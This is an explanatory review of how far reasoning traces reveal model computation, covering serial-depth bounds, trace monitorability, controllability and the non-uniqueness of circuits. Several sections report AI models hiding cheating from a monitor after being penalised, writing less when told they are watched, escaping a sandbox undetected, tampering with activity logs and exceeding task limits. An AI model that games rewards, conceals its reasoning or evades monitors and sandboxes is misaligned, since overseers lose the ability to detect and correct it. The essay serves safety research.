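A transformer can perform only so many steps in a row before it has to produce a token. This limit gives auditors their strongest argument that they can learn about a computation by reading the model's reasoning, because the limit comes from the network's design rather than from what training rewarded. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) used it in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* to argue that models have to think out loud on hard tasks.

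A result that the model doesn't write down can only move up through the layers. If a task needs a longer chain of dependent steps than the layers can perform, some intermediate results have to pass through the text.

It is hard to say how long a computation must be before a model has to reason in text. The number of layers is a poor measure of length, because one layer contains many operations and engineers can draw the boundaries between layers in different places.

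### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure that avoids this problem. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations a model can perform between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the tokens.

To calculate it, they treat the network as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Adding 7, 8 and 6 has a depth of 2, because the circuit adds two of the numbers and then adds the third. Running operations side by side doesn't increase the depth, so adding 1,000 numbers has a depth of only 10. The circuit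 can add them in pairs, then add the pairs' totals, and so on.

Many circuits compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the function that a network with weights $\theta$ computes, $C$ is any circuit that computes it, and $P$ is a path through $C$. The size of $C$ may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without this limit, $C$ could be a table with the answer to every possible input, and very long computations would look shallow.

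Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count the operations in the network as built. They illustrate this with a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps.
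- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), which takes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them, which takes 3.

The total is 9. The same method gives these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Upper bound | At the longest text the model accepts |
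|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4{,}370 + 8 \log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6{,}036 + 10 \log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8{,}482 + 16 \log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Text length makes little difference, since doubling it adds only 20 to the bound for the largest model. Most of the depth comes from ordinary arithmetic within the layers. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so each accounts for about 190 of the 11,662 operations, which together amount to far fewer steps of reasoning.

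Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a bound from a network's code in a few seconds, though its bounds are about 28 percent higher than the ones they calculated by hand. The program gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many feed-forward units in a layer. The bound for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token, is 11,268. They infer that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. Their example has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which explains part of the difference, but the bound per layer is also lower, at about 146 compared with 235.

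### What the bound can establish

Gemma 3 27B can't perform more than 11,662 dependent operations between two tokens. This is an upper bound, and the network's actual limit may be much lower. The model may or may not write out a computation that needs only a few dependent operations.

To apply the argument to a task, an auditor also needs to know how many steps the task requires in sequence, and the steps a person would take are a bad guide. A person would work through a hundred reshufflings one by one, but the networks that Li and colleagues studied needed only about seven layers. Proofs that a task has no such shortcut are rare. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that are solvable in polynomial time cannot be solved by any shallow circuit, including planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices with uncertain results. For most questions that people ask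 language models, nobody has such a result.

The argument also depends on the network's design. In the table below, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the length of each vector, $T$ the number of tokens and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning as tokens | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network, which passes a vector from each position to the next | $(L + T)\log D$ |
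| Transformer that feeds its last vector back in instead of a token | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Model with a lasting memory of unreadable vectors | no limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

The third design affects trace audits most. If Gemma 3 27B reasoned for 1,000 steps in vectors that nobody could read, its bound would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million. Such a model could reason through very long chains and write down only the answer.

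### How much text a problem needs

Depth is only one constraint. Deciding whether a string of 1,000 zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros has a depth of little more than 10, well within the bound for any Gemma 3 model. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) examines another constraint, the amount of information about a long input that can reach the point where the model produces a token.

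Their abstract model of a transformer cuts the input at an arbitrary point. The later part receives an $a$-bit summary of the earlier part and can look up $b$ of the earlier tokens. Both numbers stay fixed as the input grows. If no fixed $a$ and $b$ are enough to solve a problem in one step, the model needs reasoning tokens.

The majority problem shows why a fixed-size summary becomes too small for long strings. Suppose the summary has 3 bits, and so eight possible values. Take nine possible first halves of a 160-symbol string, one for each count of ones from 36 to 44. At least two of them must share a summary, say the halves with 38 and 41 ones. If the second half of the string has 42 ones, the totals are 80 and 83 out of 160, so the right answers are "no" and "yes". The later part of the model receives the same summary for both strings, so it gets one of them wrong. The later part can also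 look up a few earlier symbols, so the proof gives all the first halves the same symbols in the places it would look.

Tomlinson and colleagues extended this reasoning to models that write before answering. They constructed pairs of inputs that have different answers but that the model cannot distinguish at any step, so it writes the same trace for both. Such pairs exist as long as the trace is short compared with the input. They conclude that the majority problem needs a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the length of the input ($\Omega(n)$). They proved the same bound for finding three numbers in a list that satisfy an equation. For deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a route between two points, they proved that the number of tokens must be at least proportional to the number of links.

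Pointer chasing needs much less text. Each row of a table points to another row, and the model has to follow these pointers for a given number of steps. If row 17 points to 402, row 402 to 88 and row 88 to 731, three steps from row 17 lead to row 731. A model with fixed $a$ and $b$ can't solve the general problem without writing intermediate tokens, but Tomlinson and colleagues proved that the number of tokens it needs grows with the length of the chain, not the size of the table. The trace "402, 88, 731" would be enough for a table of 1,000 rows or 100,000.

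These proofs assume that $a$ and $b$ don't grow with the input, and that the vocabulary doesn't grow so fast that a single token could store a whole count. They describe how the number of tokens needed for the hardest inputs grows with input length, so they don't imply that a string of 1,000 symbols needs 1,000 tokens, or that a model will fail on a string of 20 symbols without reasoning in text.

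Experiments with commercial models fit the theory. On the three problems with proportional bounds, GPT-5.2's reasoning token count grew roughly in proportion to the input size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens, and performance fell substantially when the token budget was too small. But Dai and Fan's counting test showed that writing more tokens does not guarantee success.

### Written does not mean readable

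If a model must reason in text to solve a problem, the text must contain some of the computation's state, but a person may not be able to understand it. In the pointer example, a model could shift every row number by 10, like the Catalan program that Levy and colleagues describe. The trace would have the same number of tokens and satisfy the same lower bound, but it would name the wrong rows.

In the basic version of the abstract model that Tomlinson and colleagues use, copying out the entire input once, with $n + 1$ tokens, is enough to solve any problem. They regard this as an unrealistic loophole and add a condition that closes it, but it illustrates that a lower bound on token count fixes only the amount of text. A trace could meet the bound without containing anything a reader would recognise as a step.

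In the 2024 paper *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers to write a row of dots, called filler tokens, where their reasoning would normally go. With the dots, the networks solved artificial problems that they could not solve by answering immediately. Since every dot is the same, the useful work must have been in the vectors that the networks computed at those positions. The networks needed special training to use the dots, which allowed more parallel computation but not a longer chain of dependent steps, because a dot can't carry a result back to the first layer. The result is therefore consistent with the depth argument, but it shows that a long trace is not in itself evidence that the text contains the reasoning.

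Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user of their measure decide which points in a computation are readable. They suggest two tests. One is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text. The other is whether training pushed the text towards human writing or towards something else. Predicting human text pushes it towards human writing, while rewarding correct answers may push it elsewhere. They think training on human text still influences traces more, but that this could change if developers greatly expand reinforcement learning. They also accept Levy and colleagues' point that legible tokens need not explain the algorithm.

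METR's tests with difficult clues suggest that traces are usually readable when a model needs them, but this evidence covers only the models and clues tested, and no theorem guarantees the same for others.

### Models that reason in vectors

Some models replace most or all of their written reasoning with vectors. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares such models with ones that reason in text. It tests how well various monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint in mathematics and question-answering tasks. For the vector models, the monitors used probes or translated the vectors back into words.

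The monitors' performance depended more on the task, and on how much of the model's internals they could use, than on whether the model reasoned in text or vectors. So reasoning in vectors need not prevent detection in general, but it does prevent detection by outsiders who can only read text, who carry out most trace audits.

Looped transformers are a less extreme case. They pass the same vectors through some of their layers several times before producing a token, and each pass lengthens the chain of unwritten steps. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture to let models compute for longer before each token. Independent evidence about such models is scarce. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability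 of Looped Language Models* (2026) identifies only one open family, Ouro, that reasons well and lets researchers vary the number of loops.

### What monitors catch

Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can detect or predict a stated property of the model's behaviour. It requires a reliable association between the text and the behaviour, but does not establish which components produced either. If a model wrote "this is a shortcut" whenever it was about to cheat, and only then, its cheating would be perfectly monitorable even if deleting that sentence did not change its behaviour.

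*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides tests of this ability into three types. In an intervention test, the monitor judges whether researchers added something, such as a hint, to the prompt. In an outcome test, it judges whether the response has some property, such as cheating. In a process test, it tries to identify the steps the model used to solve a problem, but even this test measures only how well the monitor guesses.

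The best-known outcome result comes from a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues. While training on programming tasks, a reasoning model learned to make tests pass without writing code that worked. A second model, used to detect this cheating, caught about 60 percent of cases when it had only the first model's actions and 95 percent when it also had the trace.

The researchers then penalised the model whenever the monitor found evidence of cheating in its trace. The model stopped writing about cheating but kept cheating. Traces that predict behaviour well can therefore stop doing so once training depends on their content, and an auditor who sees only the later traces would find no sign of the change.

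*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that substantially restored monitorability in models whose traces had become less informative, including some that researchers had trained against a monitor. The method also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models whose traces had not degraded. This is useful for safety, but a model may learn to write text that predicts its behaviour without learning to describe its computation.

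Guan and colleagues found that, in practical settings, monitors with access to traces did better than monitors with access only to actions, and that longer traces were usually easier to monitor. They scored monitors with the same product of two rates that Ivanova and colleagues used to compare readers with probes. OpenAI's research also found that a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a larger one with a short trace, according to the Russian magazine Инк. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power for each answer, so developers have a financial reason to choose the larger one.

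### How well models can control their traces

A monitor is less useful if the model can change what it writes while still solving the problem. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities published a test of this ability, which they call controllability. They gave models ordinary problems with an instruction about the trace, such as not to write "chromosome" in the reasoning for a genetics question.

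The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most models followed the instruction in less than 10 percent of their traces, but controlled their final answers 38 to 69 percent of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid "XOR", used the word several times, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then used it four more times. The Decoder gives the highest score as 36.1 percent, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives it as 15.4 percent. Both give the lowest as 0.1 percent.

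Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control. OpenAI found that control fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning, and described the low scores as good news for monitoring.

OpenAI's later test of GPT-6 Astra on more than 13,000 such tasks was less reassuring. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the model followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. These three figures are comparable with one another, but not directly with the 0.3 percent that The Decoder reports for GPT-5.4 Thinking on traces of 10,000 characters, because control is harder to maintain in a longer trace.

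Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, support the same conclusion. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces, but that they still struggled to do so throughout traces of tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models that were explicitly told to leave content out, so its results don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

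In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning text were no better at evading monitors. Controllability measures what a model can do when asked, so an auditor should not treat a high score as evidence that a particular trace is deceptive.

### Why recent models write less of what they compute

The other trend is that models can do more before they write anything. AISI measures this with mathematics problems that a model has to solve without written working, and rates their difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes. For GPT-6 Astra, ifeng reports a figure of about 40 minutes.

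The result doesn't contradict the depth argument, even though a student's 40 minutes may contain many dependent steps. A model may have learned shortcuts that a student doesn't know, and looping would give it more steps before each token. But the argument now covers fewer tasks. A year earlier, an auditor might have assumed that a model needed its trace for a moderately hard competition problem, but an auditor would now need evidence to assume this of GPT-6 Astra.

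Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes at OpenAI. They used two stand-ins for monitorability: how well models solve problems without a trace, and how well they control the trace when they write one. They found that models solve more without a trace when their base model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of ordinary text. If $p_i$ is the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

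$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Developers reduce perplexity because doing so generally makes models more capable, so this cause of reduced monitorability is hard to avoid. draganover collected evidence for the same relationship from other sources.

Wang and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without a written trace. This qualifies an earlier statement, reported by Gizmodo, in which Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed GPT-6 Astra's reduced monitorability to greater model intelligence rather than architectural changes. Both factors can contribute, and the summary of the later study does not give each one's share of the decrease.

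The November study by Wang and colleagues reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control of the trace, whereas the March study found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced it more than tenfold. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards and which data it uses, so more reinforcement learning will not necessarily keep traces hard to control.

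Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect, but expect traces to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. Tests of monitoring already suggest this. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When researchers told the model that a monitor was reading its trace, it sometimes wrote much less. Some successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning text.

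This decline has limits. OpenAI has found no evidence that GPT-6 Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that require less reasoning. This fits the depth argument, since a model can leave out only what it can compute without writing. Most of the evidence for the decline also comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitor. ifeng reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, the attempts remained visible in their traces.

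AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend in its pre-release tests of models. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

In an AISI simulation, models tried to escape a sandbox, an environment that restricts what software can reach, under a monitor without access to their reasoning traces. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The model refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of the total. The monitor caught nearly all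 the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

The monitor read only actions, so this result is not evidence that traces have become less informative. It does make the loss of readable traces more serious, because a monitor that can't rely on actions needs the text more.

### When a trace made the monitor worse

More text does not always help a monitor detect violations. In another security simulation by AISI, GPT-6 Astra broke its rules while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra monitored it. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when it had only the record of actions and 51 percent when it also had the full reasoning trace.

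Exame notes that OpenAI's system card, which reports tests of a new model, does not give the number of violations or explain the result. If both rates describe the same set of records, the set must contain at least 37, because no smaller number produces both percentages. With 37 records, the monitor would have missed 7 and then 19. If the records were independent, chance would rarely cause a difference that large, but repeated runs of one scenario often resemble each other.

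We would also need the false alarm rate to interpret the change. A monitor that reads a plausible justification may become less likely to flag runs in general, so it would miss more violations but also raise fewer false alarms. If it raised no false alarms in either condition, its score on the measure Guan and colleagues use would fall from 0.81 to 0.49.

The trace may have contained a persuasive reason for breaking the rules, or so much material that the monitor overlooked the relevant actions. Financial Express reports that in AISI's simulated attacks with GPT-6 Astra, the model often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and then exceeded them. A careful reader could use such text as good evidence of a violation, so the failure here may lie more with the reader than with the trace.

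AISI also raises the possibility that models from the same family have similar blind spots. A monitor from a different developer would help to test this, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full traces. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

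## Which claims about mechanism does an audit of text support?

A monitor needs only a reliable link between a trace and one kind of behaviour. An auditor who wants to explain how a model works needs more evidence, and the amount depends on the claim. The table lists five claims about a strategy S, from weakest to strongest. The sample sentences use the row of marks spaced 7 apart, and their figures are hypothetical.

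| Claim | Evidence it needs | Sentence an auditor could write |
|---|---|---|
| Display: the text displays S | Traces of known origin, written coding rules and a measure of agreement | "We labelled 140 of 200 raw traces as fixed-stride recognition. A second coder's labels agreed with ours, with a kappa of 0.82." |
| Outcome: S goes with success or failure | The same labels, scored answers and problems of similar difficulty | "The answer was right in 126 of those 140 traces and in 30 of the other 60." |
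| Prediction: the model behaves as S predicts on altered inputs | New problems on which S and its rivals predict different answers | "When we moved the later marks, the model gave the answer that a constant spacing predicts on 88 of 100 rows." |
| Dependence: the written steps of S affect the answer | Traces with edited steps, and controls for the edit itself | "When we changed the written spacing from 7 to 8, the answer changed to match in 81 of 100 traces." |
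| Implementation: the network carries out S through identified components | Interventions on those components, with controls and a search for rival explanations | "Giving these units the values they have in a row with a spacing of 8 changed the answer as multiplication predicts on 85 of 100 rows. The same swap in random units did not." |

An audit of text alone can support the display and outcome claims. The prediction claim needs new inputs, the dependence claim needs edited traces, and the implementation claim needs measurements inside the network.

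The claim that a network uses the strategy written in its trace and the claim that it depends on the written text need separate tests. A network that holds the 7 internally and multiplies by it implements the strategy even if the written 7 has no effect. Dependence on the text doesn't establish the strategy either, because a network may only be copying the last number in its trace.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims like these using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are association (does A occur with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and the counterfactual (would this particular output have been different if A had been different?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

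The outcome claim describes only an association. If a model mostly writes about a constant spacing when the row is short, and short rows are easier, those traces will reach the right answer more often even if the strategy doesn't help. Altering inputs, editing traces and swapping activations are all interventions, and they usually measure average effects over many runs. To explain one particular answer, an auditor also has to specify what would have stayed the same if the cause had been different.

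Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims, from 50 papers about the internal workings of models, with the evidence for them. They found that about half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged the wording largely by its verbs, such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the result suggests ambiguous language more than wrong findings.

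### What text can rule out

Text is weak evidence for a mechanism, but it can refute some claims about one. If a raw trace contains no derivation, the model did not derive its answer in writing. In Dai and Fan's counting test, for example, a written tally stopped at 93, so it cannot have produced the answer 198 if the text was a raw trace. The network may still have counted internally.

Like a gap, a contradiction in a reasoning trace can show that the text leaves out part of the computation. Barez and colleagues describe a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the longest side is 16, then adds 13 to the other two sides without comment and gets the right answer, 30. Using 16 would have given 33, so the 13 came from somewhere other than the written calculation. The text doesn't establish Barez and colleagues' claim that the model detected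 the mistake internally and corrected it, because the model may have recalled the familiar 5-12-13 triangle and never used the 16.

A formal check of the text can rule out more claims about mechanism. Valmeekam and colleagues trained models to solve mazes, and some of the models gave correct paths after writing invalid search logs. These models therefore did not find those paths by correctly carrying out the search algorithm in writing.

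### Traces in a fixed format

Such checks are hard to run on ordinary prose, so some researchers train models to write traces that a program can read. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (2025) describes models whose traces look like Python code. Each step has a name from a limited vocabulary for the task, and the trace marks the step's inputs and output. A trace for the sum of 7, 8 and 6 might contain a step called "add", with inputs 7 and 8 and output 15.

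The format did not make the models less accurate. They beat models of similar size by nearly ten percentage points on the kinds of task they were built for, and remained competitive with specialised models on a new kind of medical question. The researchers then audited the traces using handwritten rules to find patterns known to cause trouble on a task, and a statistical model of typical step sequences to flag unusual ones. Both methods were effective at flagging probable errors.

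These traces help most with the display and outcome claims. Coders have little room to disagree when the model labels its own steps, and a program can compare the patterns of right and wrong answers. The format should also make dependence easier to test, because a researcher can change the output of one step and check whether later steps use the new value.

An audit of the text does not help establish the implementation claim, that the network performs the steps it writes. No program runs these steps. If a trace says to add 7 and 8 and then gives 15, the network generated the 15 as a token like any other and may not have obtained it by adding. When a model calls a real calculator, however, the calculator's code determines the result. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) excludes such calls from its criticism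 of traces on the similar ground that they must have a meaning outside the model.

### One small network, thousands of explanations

An auditor who looks inside the network for the components that perform the computation may still be unable to settle the implementation claim, because several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

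The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the task. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output agreed with the neuron's activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

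They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of each. They tested each match with activation patching and counted it as perfect if the network's output always changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

When the researchers widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks they trained had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

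These totals overstate the number of substantially different explanations, because a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two. But the two algorithms are substantially different, and the network passed the test for both.

The test also depends on how researchers translate activations into the steps of an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They also got perfect scores from untrained language models with random weights. The proof does not apply if the translation has to be linear, but a linear translation may miss information that a network stores in another form. An auditor should state which translations were allowed and run the same test on an untrained network.

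### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for competing circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 on a standard task in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Given a sentence such as "After Ann and Paul had lunch, Paul gave a book to", the model should rate "Ann" as a more likely next word than "Paul".

Their method finds one circuit, then searches for another with a penalty for reusing connections. It found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections that shared only 96, or 4.1 percent of the connections in either. Each circuit chose the right name every time with the rest of the model's connections switched off. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

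Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no single privileged mechanism, but some of their results point to a common core. The 11 shared connections alone chose the right name more than 90 percent of the time. When the researchers excluded three of these connections from the search, they found no circuit that scored above 80 percent on the whole task. They found good circuits without the three only when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

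A stricter test of success also leaves less room for competing circuits. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6 percent when they only had to select the right name, and 34 percent when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Different circuits may also implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small language models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the prompt, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by the circuits for most ranges achieved at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance.

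To check that their tests could find a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the rules, but they could still miss small effects or differences between token positions. Even so, the study gives good reason not to infer two mechanisms from two wiring diagrams.

Interventions on groups of neurons raise similar problems. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. In 26 of 32 cases across three models, the answer then began with the intermediate result, such as "France". This never happened with 12 random neurons.

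Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 28 cases, the full group made the model rank the intermediate result above the right answer. In 17 of those, at least two subsets with no neurons in common each had the same effect. An auditor who had found only one of these subsets might have called it the mechanism.

In a simpler test on capital cities, the chosen neurons passed the usual checks but apparently carried no information about the question. Switching them off reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. But the neurons had almost the same values for every question, and replacing their values with those from other questions made almost no difference. The model depended on a roughly constant signal from them, whatever the question.

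A circuit can also be too general to explain a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, at the level of whole components, circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same feed-forward blocks. Before claiming that a component implements fixed-stride recognition, an auditor should check that it isn't equally important for unrelated tasks.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

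Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation may not need to be unique to be useful, if it predicts what a model will do or lets people control it. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Chen and colleagues similarly say that the circuits they found are meaningful and affect the model's output, but that each is only one way to perform the task.

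Yavuz's results partly support this reply. Each group of neurons had similar effects when the question was rephrased, so an explanation that was not unique still predicted the results of new interventions. The effects were much weaker on other questions.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on the tested cases may not generalise. For example, an edit to a model's knowledge may stop working when someone paraphrases the question. Two explanations can agree on every input in a study and disagree on the next, so researchers who haven't ruled out the second can't know when the first will fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that even a practical test can reward spurious explanations if it has no baseline. It also notes that anyone who claims to have found the network's true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

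To claim that a circuit's units are how the model finds the answer, an auditor must show that the circuit is unique. Uniqueness isn't needed for the weaker claim that changing those units changes the answer in a particular way on similar rows. In practice, an auditor can usually defend the claim that the units form a circuit for the answer, but not that they form the only one.

Competing circuit explanations matter less if they describe the same strategy carried out by different neurons. But the XOR network shows that researchers can have complete access to a network and still be unsure which strategy it uses.

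### Where researchers disagree

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation of the model. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 medical papers. They accept traces as a means of communication, but want researchers to verify a trace before relying on it as an explanation.

Three kinds of check on a reasoning trace have been proposed. Researchers can change or remove written steps, which tests whether the answer depends on them. They can intervene on the activations linked to each step, which can provide evidence that the model carries out those steps internally. They can also train a second model to distinguish traces that produced an answer from plausible altered versions. This last check is the weakest, because whoever labels the training examples has to assume that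 the original traces produced the answers and that the altered versions would not have.

Barez and colleagues also argue that the design of transformers makes full explanations unlikely. A network may recall that the square root of 144 is 12 while calculating it in parallel, and a step-by-step account will usually describe only one of these routes. This is a good reason to expect omissions, but it doesn't show that the model didn't use the route described in the text.

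Kambhampati and colleagues reject reading traces as thought. They accept that writing intermediate tokens improves answers and that some passages may be interpretable as reasoning. But they think the resemblance to reasoning may be accidental, so users should verify the answer itself rather than use the trace to decide whether to trust it.

Zaman and Srivastava defend traces as partial but useful evidence, and recommend combining them with edits and internal measurements. Barez and colleagues also accept that a trace can give enough insight for a particular task without matching the computation step by step, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

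Much of their remaining disagreement is about what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues require the steps to be correct, to affect the answer and to include all the relevant causes. Zaman and Srivastava require the text to match the computation that matters for the decision, but allow omissions. Suppose a model follows the mistaken plan in its trace about Janet's ducks and reaches the wrong answer as a result. The trace would be faithful for Zaman and Srivastava but not for Barez and colleagues, even if both groups agreed on what happened inside the model.

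The word "reasoning" causes a similar problem because people use it in different senses. Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the trace leads logically to the solution, while others use the word for any process that reliably solves hard problems. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that what matters is whether a system can apply an algorithm reliably, "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". Linzen's criterion is a prediction claim, which researchers can test with new inputs.

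Other disagreements are about facts, such as how much of a trace affects the answer. Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study of leading open models in which 30 to 60 percent of the steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematics questions. Both critics and defenders can cite this result, since the remaining steps had more effect.

Another question is whether expressions of insight accompany internal changes. DeepSeek's researchers drew attention to an "aha" in one of their model's traces. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model has no internal state that could suddenly change, and that its next forward pass differs only in having one extra token of input. This goes too far, because the network computes new activations at every token. Boppana and colleagues also trained probes and found a modest link between such expressions and internal changes, though this link is not evidence of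 humanlike insight.

The groups also disagree about whether developers should keep traces readable. Researchers who value monitorability think they should. Kambhampati and colleagues would let developers train models to write whatever tokens give the best answers, even if people could no longer read them. They found that people who saw a trace or its summary were more likely to accept a wrong answer. That is a good reason not to show traces to users as proof, but a weaker reason to make them unreadable to auditors, who can test them.

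### From text to mechanism in three abstracts

Readers can use the five claims to judge how far a paper's evidence goes. In their abstract, Barez and colleagues describe chains of thought as frequently "diverging from the true hidden computations that drive a model's predictions". This is a claim about what networks compute, so it needs the same internal evidence as an implementation claim. Most of the paper's evidence comes from hint tests and similar experiments, which show only that traces often leave out a cause. The paper also cites the traced addition of 36 and 59, but a single case can't show that divergence is frequent.

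Valmeekam and colleagues conclude in their abstract that their results challenge the assumption that chains of thought "reflect or induce predictable reasoning behaviors". Models trained on logs from the wrong mazes still found correct paths, which refutes the general assumption that a trace can help only if its steps are valid. But "reflect" describes how the text relates to the computation, and the researchers compared logs with solutions, not with activations.

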